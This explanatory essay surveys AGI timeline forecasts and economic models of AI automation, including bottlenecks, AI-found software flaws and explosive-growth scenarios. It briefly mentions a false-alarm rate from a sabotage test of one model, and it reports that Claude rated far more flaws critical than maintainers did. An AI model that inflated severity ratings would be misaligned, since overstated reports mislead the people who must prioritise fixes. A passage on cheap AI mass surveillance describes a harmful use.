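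Taken literally, both definitions go well beyond a human-level machine, which only has to match a competent adult at nearly everything. But the two groups may have pictured different machines. People asked about tasks could imagine a machine that does whatever somebody specifies, which is close to a tireless machine that can do a very wide range of tasks. People asked about occupations had to imagine a machine that does the whole job of a surgeon or researcher, including deciding what needs doing. If so, the 2042 forecast is partly about tireless machines, and the 2098 forecast is closer to one about human-level machines. Nobody asked respondents what they pictured, so this is only a plausible reading. The difference matters because the earlier date gets most of the publicity, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

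### Doubts about present methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about methods instead of dates. In its 2025 survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The accompanying study identified weaknesses including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

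The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Only 31% chose the theme on robots and bodies, where AAAI (2025) warns of self-selection. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people out of 147. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Reasoning models were new in early 2025, and researchers could disagree about whether the systems of late 2026 are larger versions of those models or something different.

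Researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon, as a small poll from October 2026 shows. Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. These three groups make up 66%, so at least 18% of the researchers must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away.

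### The dates given in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its definition of AGI is much more precise. The system must be on sale, outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

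According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, an expert who held the median views on both likelihood and timing would reach a 50% probability of AGI only in about 2057.

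LEAP asked about occupations, but its answer was much closer to AI Impacts' date for tasks. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, which may explain much of the 56-year gap. The comparison is loose because LEAP asked different people more than a year later.

Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the platform Metaculus was 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020, it was about fifty years away. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, in a survey of volunteers. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive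 as soon as 2027.

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its latest predictions with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong. Jensen Huang would presumably already count it as correct. Benaich graded the previous year's ten predictions himself, marking two right, five partly right and three wrong.

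### Predictions that came too soon

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can. He was also too optimistic about narrower tasks. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Other early forecasts have been more accurate. Most of the audience Donald Michie polled in London in 1972 expected human-level machines to take at least fifty years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040–2050, which is still a common answer ten years later. These survey answers don't fit the familiar joke that AGI is always twenty years away.

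Recent overestimates come mainly from prominent individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. The one success was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four predictions failed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger collects the most publicized predictions, so its score can't show how good forecasts are in general. Still, all three predictions about jobs or whole areas of work failed, while the successful one was about a competition with a mark scheme.

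TechBullion reports that Musk has since moved his date for AGI to the end of 2026, which is less than a month away. In February, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

### Predictions that came too late

The largest errors in the other direction have been in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in three years. The researchers also rightly expected wiring a new house to be hard for AI, but they thought AI would do it before solving such a problem, in 17 years, and electricians still do that work.

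After one success, forecasters still did not expect the next. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance to any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. According to thezvi, Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" in October, five weeks before Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and was still 2035 a week before the announcement, although some forecasters there had probably not updated their entries. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% probability to a proof within about forty days and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

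A few people did much better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that there would be a proof by the end of 2026, and won $200. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival solved one about two months after that period ended. The superforecaster Dan Mayland took Hassabis seriously and gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel's medians were about 20%.

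The rule for counting a problem as solved may have lowered those medians. The panel required the Clay Institute to recognize the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this delay, so his forecast should not be read as his opinion of what AI could do by then. He will almost certainly score well on that question, even though the mathematics is already done.

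Forecasters have been too cautious about AI in other fields besides mathematics. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and language models later did much better on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading than people had predicted there. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters underestimated AI the most. Yet they did about as well as the subject experts across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, including those on war and climate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Expecting slow change is usually wise, but that habit may mislead forecasters about AI.

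LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in spring 2026. They expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

### One year ahead

One-year forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 volunteers, made around the start of 2025, with what happened.

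| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
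| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and they predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for human-level machines.

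### Have the errors followed the kind of task?

The boldest forecasts about jobs predicted change too early, while surveys and tournaments predicted famous proofs much too late. This may be because AI has progressed faster on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement, or because the forecasters were different. Most of the predictions about jobs came from executives, who had products to sell and often gave no probability. Most of the cautious predictions came from academics and tournament forecasters. The revenue figures are also evidence against a simple rule that people overestimate how useful AI will be, since even enthusiasts predicted only about half the actual revenue.

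Forecasting itself is a useful test, because no one can tell whether a forecast was good until the outcome is known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver said machines would match the best human forecasters in 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an analysis in July 2026 put AI level with superforecasters, and that in September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus tournament for the first time.

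Developers managed this partly by turning a judgement task into one they could check. They give a model only the information available before some past event, ask for a forecast and compare it with what happened. They can repeat this thousands of times without waiting for the future. This method would be harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because there is no record of what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Whether machines will remain poor at some kind of judgement therefore depends partly on whether developers can use past records to score a model's answers.

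AI Impacts' date for tasks has moved earlier in every survey. Well-informed forecasters should be surprised in both directions about equally often, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that researchers have been slow to respond to evidence. But the surveys all fall within one period of rapid progress, and may reflect the same large surprise several times. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the chance implied by one betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. thezvi, who was not cautious about AI, thought this rise was too large.

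Expert opinion is therefore good evidence that human-level machines could arrive within the working lives of people now in their thirties, but weak evidence about which decade. For checkable tasks, the recent record is a reason to expect earlier dates than the surveys give. It is a much weaker reason to expect earlier dates for whole occupations, because the boldest forecasts of that kind have failed.

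## What would machines that are only tireless and attentive do to the economy?

If forecasts about whole occupations keep failing, firms may get many tireless machines but no human-level ones. Economists already have a way to estimate what the tireless machines would be worth, because most earlier machines also took over some tasks and left others to people.

### A job as a set of tasks

In the task model of production, work consists of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply. The gain is roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by the fraction of that cost the machine saves. If an audit firm spends 30% of its budget on matching invoices and a machine halves that cost, the firm's total costs fall by 15%.

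Hulten's theorem, proved by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, extends this calculation to a whole economy. It holds for small changes, and economists can use it without knowing how the tasks fit together. In a competitive economy, firms have already spread their money so that the last dollar is equally valuable in every use, which means a dollar saved on invoices is worth a dollar wherever it is spent next.

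The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in a paper he circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. In two experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%, or about 14.4% of all costs once he allowed for equipment. The gain in total productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment, is therefore

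0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the whole ten years. Acemoglu regarded this as an upper limit, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. His first draft put the gain at 0.71% and then cut it to less than 0.55% to allow for harder tasks. The passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) describes these as tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success, so they are judgement tasks under another name.

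The estimate depends on old inputs. One experiment used the first ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the other used a customer-support assistant built on the older GPT-3 and introduced in 2020–21. The 23% came from a study of computer vision. Marginal Revolution considered it plausible that AI would add 0.71 percentage points every year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and also got 0.7 points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists the four ways AI could raise productivity in his framework. His figure covers two, taking over tasks and helping people with them. It leaves out improvements to machines that already do a task, and tasks that nobody does yet.

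A tireless machine much better than the models in those experiments might profitably do 20% of all work at half the cost. By Hulten's theorem, productivity would then rise by 10% over ten years, or about one percentage point a year.

That would be a large gain by recent standards. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), American output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by 2.2% a year since. AI is not an obvious explanation for the difference, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is no faster than the average for that period. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, as they have recently done by buying a lot of computers.

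These figures are too imprecise to show whether Acemoglu is right. In November the bureau revised its second-quarter growth rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change about ten times the annual gain he expects. But if AI were already adding several percentage points a year, the effect would be hard to miss.

### What half the tasks are worth

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when a machine makes a task almost free. The economic gain then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, inputs are poor substitutes. In an audit, for example, matching more invoices does little to make up for fewer judgements about bad debts.

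Suppose that output *Y* depends on many equally important tasks, that *y* is the amount of each task, and that σ is the elasticity between them:

*Y* = (average of *y*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, so output is one divided by the average of 1/*y*. When every task is at 1, output is 1. If machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, 1/*y* falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others, so the average is one half and output is 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets twice as much labour, so its 1/*y* falls to one half, the average falls to a quarter and output rises to 4.

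Better machines can't raise output any further, because their half of the work is already unlimited. In general, if machines take over a share β of the tasks, output can rise by at most a factor of (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay put and (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)) when they move.

| Share of tasks that machines do without limit | Elasticity | Greatest output if workers stay put | Greatest output if workers move |
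|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between labour and capital, which is related but not the same.

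Under the formula, even a spectacular improvement adds little to the economy if it is narrow. Software makes up about 2% of American output. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer, or 4% if every programmer found other work. Software would add more than that only if it took over tasks outside the software industry.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks left to people "weak links", and looked for their effects in American data since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast. The estimate is rough because Jones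 and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

If the 87% is even roughly right, a machine that takes over every task people can specify, and then stops, would bring rapid growth only for a while. After that, the economy would be in much the same position as one that had stopped automating in 1950. In the Jones and Tonetti model, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows past patterns. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, which machines that are only tireless and attentive by definition can't do.

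*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to these weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, mainly because it expects machines to take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes. This objection to Jones's dates, and perhaps to his view of what machines will be able to do, is much weaker if machines never acquire judgement.

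### Proofs for ordinary software

Software shows what happens when attention becomes abundant, because programs need more careful reading than people have ever been able to give them. Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it always behaves as intended. This used to be far too expensive for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

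Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library varied input to try to make it crash but can try only some of the possible inputs. It turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input up to a certain size causes a crash, then wrote a proof, which was checked by Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points and run to about 180 million lines. One of the faults Claude found appears only with about 64 megabytes of input, which helps to explain why years of testing had missed it. Claude repaired such faults and then proved the repaired versions safe.

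The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. It also covers only what is in the statement being proved. "This program never crashes" is easy to write because it is much the same for every program. But the rules for a payroll program are in employment law, contracts and what the payroll staff know, and somebody has to collect them before any proof can start.

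Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, find that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with that decision, but Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* and adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When researchers supplied the rule, the model found all 21 by writing informal proofs. When it had to work out the rule from the code, it found 11 with its best method. The code was the same both times, so closer attention would not have made up the difference.

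The gap may not last. In the harder version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Recent models have memorised many of the older bugs from their training, which probably inflates their scores, but Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. People have not kept up with the increase. Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source programs by 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

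| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or its partners had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 629 |

Maintainers are the people who look after a program, often unpaid. In late May the list contained 23,019 possible flaws and 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Since then it has grown by about 91 possible flaws a day, while maintainers have fixed about three a day. The comparison is a little unfair because fixes always come later than reports, but maintainers would have to fix flaws far faster to catch up.

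Writing the repair is often the easy part, as the work on the 123 libraries showed. A maintainer also has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether the repair will break something for other users, and whether the flaw matters enough to deal with this week. Models are noticeably poor at this last judgment. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, finds that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Help Net Security's article describes a flaw that Claude rated critical but the maintainers rated low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. The source code shows little about who holds such passwords.

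The bottleneck in fixing flaws is much less severe where a program has paid engineers who know it well. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Attackers can exploit a software flaw before its maintainers fix it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. An attacker needs to find only one open flaw, so defenders have to repair every serious one. Tireless, attentive machines may therefore make software less safe for some years before they make it safer.

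### Hypotheses waiting for a test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

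Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, though these are the scientists' own estimates and two of the three sponsors sell AI. The task model would lead us to expect a growing backlog. A chemist who thinks of ideas twice as fast but has the same laboratory ends the year with more ideas and about as many results as before. She may still gain if she is good at choosing the best ideas from a longer list.

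Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, are more pessimistic in *Could AI slow science?* The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They compare efforts to produce papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. If reviewers have to read twice as many papers, good ones may even become harder to notice.

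The toll booth comparison leaves out that machines can also do some of the checking that holds work up. Proof checkers already do this in mathematics. A drug trial will still take years with AI, but a tireless machine is close to ideally suited to checking the statistics in a submitted paper.

### Clerks and accountants

The bottleneck formula also shows who would gain. Suppose that clerks do half of all tasks and accountants do the other half, in equal numbers and for equal pay, and that machines then do all the clerks' work at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if no clerk can do an accountant's work. All the income goes to the accountants, so each earns four times as much as before and the clerks earn nothing. If every clerk can retrain as an accountant, output quadruples and everybody earns four times as much as before. The accountants therefore earn the same whether or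 not the clerks join them.

Real economies will fall somewhere between these extremes. The people most at risk are those who mainly monitor and check, such as claims clerks, proofreaders and guards who watch screens. Some of them know a lot that isn't in their job descriptions and could move to the remaining work. Others would need years to acquire judgement, and employers may not want to pay for that time.

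In the formula, nearly all income eventually goes to people, because only their work is still scarce. So far the opposite has happened in America, where labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune. The share was falling long before language models, so AI may have little to do with it. But the formula assumes that machine work is practically free. While good chips and models are scarce, their owners can charge for them and keep part of the gain.

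Judgement may become scarcer. Junior auditors learn what a suspicious invoice looks like partly by matching thousands of ordinary ones. If machines do the matching, a firm that wants to train juniors this way has to pay them for work it doesn't need, and a rival can hire them once they are skilled. Each firm would then prefer to let others do the training, and the shortage would become obvious only when the current partners retire.

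### The price of watching people

A shortage of attention has long protected people's privacy. Suppose someone says and writes 16,000 words a day. A clerk reading 240 words a minute would need 67 minutes to read them, so one clerk could follow about seven people in an eight-hour day. A country that wanted to follow ten million people would need 1.4 million clerks. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, a model can read one person's words for about 19 cents a day, or $70 a year. Reading everything ten million people say and write would cost $700 million a year, which many governments could afford, and a smaller model would cost less.

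Employers could do the same to their staff much more easily, since they already hold the emails. The wholesaler might catch a thief in the warehouse this way, and it would also learn who was looking for another job.

Judgement is a bottleneck here too, but it gives people only limited protection. The false-alarm rate in the sabotage test of GPT-6 Astra was 1.5%. At that rate, a machine that checked ten million innocent people once would wrongly flag 150,000 of them. Treating those people justly would require investigators to look at each case, but a government that only wanted people to be afraid could save money by skipping that step.

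### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be very important, slow to spread and under human control. They distinguish between developing a new ability in a laboratory, turning it into a useful product, and changing how people work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades as well, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

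Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, even in medicine, where one would expect caution. Doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to be rebuilt. Alexander and his colleagues also see no reason for AI's abilities to stop near the human level.

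The evidence on how quickly AI will affect the economy is mixed. The leading AI companies earned almost twice as much in 2025 as even enthusiasts had predicted, but output per hour is growing no faster than its average since 2019. The reason may be that people are adopting AI quickly while firms are slow to reorganise around it. If so, the productivity figures will improve later, as they did with electricity.

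Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, but this may turn out to be wrong. In 2026 AI matched superforecasters and won a Metaculus tournament. It does not yet have a clear lead over the best teams, but it is closer than Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have expected.

The description "only tireless and attentive" fits these machines fairly well, because people would still decide what to build, what to prove and whom to believe. Faster adoption would bring the economy to the limits in the table sooner, but it wouldn't raise them. The limits would rise only if machines took over some of those decisions too.

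## What would machines that match people in nearly every respect do to the economy?

If machines could make those decisions too, a firm could obtain judgement by investing money, as it now obtains lorries. At present, a wholesaler with good profits can build a second warehouse within a year, but it has to hire the staff away from other firms, because investment hardly changes the number of people in a country.

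Saving alone can't keep a rich country growing. An auditor gets a lot of use from her first laptop, a little from a second and none from a third. As capital (equipment, buildings and software) accumulates around the same number of people, each addition contributes less, until all saving goes toward replacing what wears out. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

Now suppose that human-level machines, with robots for the physical work, could do every job. New equipment could then come with new machine workers to operate it, so doubling the capital would double output. If each dollar of capital, including the machine workers, yields *A* dollars of output a year, people save a share *s* of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then

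growth = *sA* − δ

Suppose machines replace people in an economy that saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year, roughly the American figure today, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. If each dollar produces a full dollar of output, it grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. Replacing people therefore lets saving sustain growth indefinitely, but growth is fast only if capital produces much more than it does now.

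### The price of a machine worker

That yield depends largely on how much a machine worker costs. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000. By their figures, the average American worker uses about $424,000 of capital, so adding a machine worker would be cheap compared with equipping it. They calculate that saving a fifth of output would be enough to produce explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year.

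The result is very sensitive to the price. With saving of 25% and wear of 5%, their formula implies the following.

| Cost of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 33% |
| $27,000 | $1.00 | 20% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.5% |

The last row applies if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also a reasonable estimate. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Nobody knows whether a human-level machine would need as much computation as a brain.

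The table also leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every $15,000 machine worker needed one, growth would be only about 4%. But a machine that worked without rest, all 168 hours of the week, would do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, which would bring growth back to about 20%.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson identified rapid progress in computing as another source of fast growth. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years while technology in general improves by 1% a year. As long as people do the jobs, world output grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years. Once machines can replace people, output grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, because progress in computing matters much more when computers also supply the labour. If computer prices stopped falling, growth in his model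 would drop back to about 4.3%.

### When growth explodes

Growth of 45% a year is very fast but steady. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use "explosion" only for growth rates that keep rising, and they distinguish two kinds. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. This happens if machines do all production while technology (*A* in the formula) keeps improving. In the extreme kind, output becomes infinite on a definite date. This can happen if machines also do all the research and earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

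In a model where each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the second takes eight and the third four, so infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. Real output can't be infinite, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth before that date.

Machines might not have to do everything for this to happen. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Let *G* be the share of research tasks that machines do and *F* their share of production tasks, and let θ measure how much earlier discoveries help with new ones. Growth explodes once

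*G* / ((1 − *F*)(1 − θ)) > 1

Ideas have become harder to find, which makes θ negative. The American data that Erdil and Besiroglu cite put θ at about −2, so machines would have to do about three-quarters of the tasks in both research and production.

But the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is probably below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45–0.87. In that case, growth explodes only if machines do every task, as in the Jones and Tonetti model. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so they never quite finish. Growth settles at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

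*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how an economy might escape this trap. Production generates data, which machines use to learn more tasks. More capital means more production and so more data, which makes further capital more useful. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output unbounded in finite time, even if people and machines are poor substitutes at any given moment. The model assumes that enough data can teach machines almost any task. Anyone who expects machines to remain merely tireless would reject that assumption, so the model can't settle the disagreement.

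### Signs in the statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked whether explosive economic growth had begun. He simulated an economy in which computers and software improve by 10% a year and can replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25). Growth takes off after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

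Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this in American data. Two were weakly present: capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. The others were absent or ambiguous. For instance, productivity growth had not accelerated, and he found no boom that the statistics had missed. He extended the two rising trends and estimated that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away.

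Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated the exercise in July 2026 with 12 indicators and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Only two gave strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, and both continue trends that began before language models. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use was close to normal. The Stanford researchers dropped one of Nordhaus's signs, a rising ratio of capital to output, because an automated economy might eventually get more from each unit of capital. The growth formula supports this decision, since very fast growth requires a high *A*.

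These tests are good evidence that no explosion has started, but poor evidence about whether one will. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines took over an extra 1% of today's tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared, so an economy twenty years from an explosion might look much like ours.

### How much does “nearly” matter?

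Under the bottleneck formula, if people kept 10% of the tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, output could still rise a hundredfold. This one-time rise would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, 26% if it took twenty, and 12% if it took forty. If people kept a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity were one-third, output could rise only eightfold, but over twenty years that would still mean growth of 11% a year, faster than during China's long boom.

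These figures assume an unlimited supply of machine workers, but somebody would have to build them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. They note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice China's best rate. This comparison makes explosive growth look somewhat easier than it would be, because China could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, although it had to build with human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that a delay of a few years between investing in machine workers and using them would lower growth only slightly.

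Land and energy would limit how long a boom could last. Buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. If land and energy use grew in proportion to output, growth of 20% a year would use up the land in 23 years and the sunlight in 38. People would presumably object to the loss of farmland long before the land ran out.

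However, resource use may not have to grow in proportion to output. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But Aghion and colleagues note that physical law limits the efficiency of power stations, which has improved only modestly. They add that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth. If an economy needs both computation and electricity, the input that is harder to improve will limit its growth.

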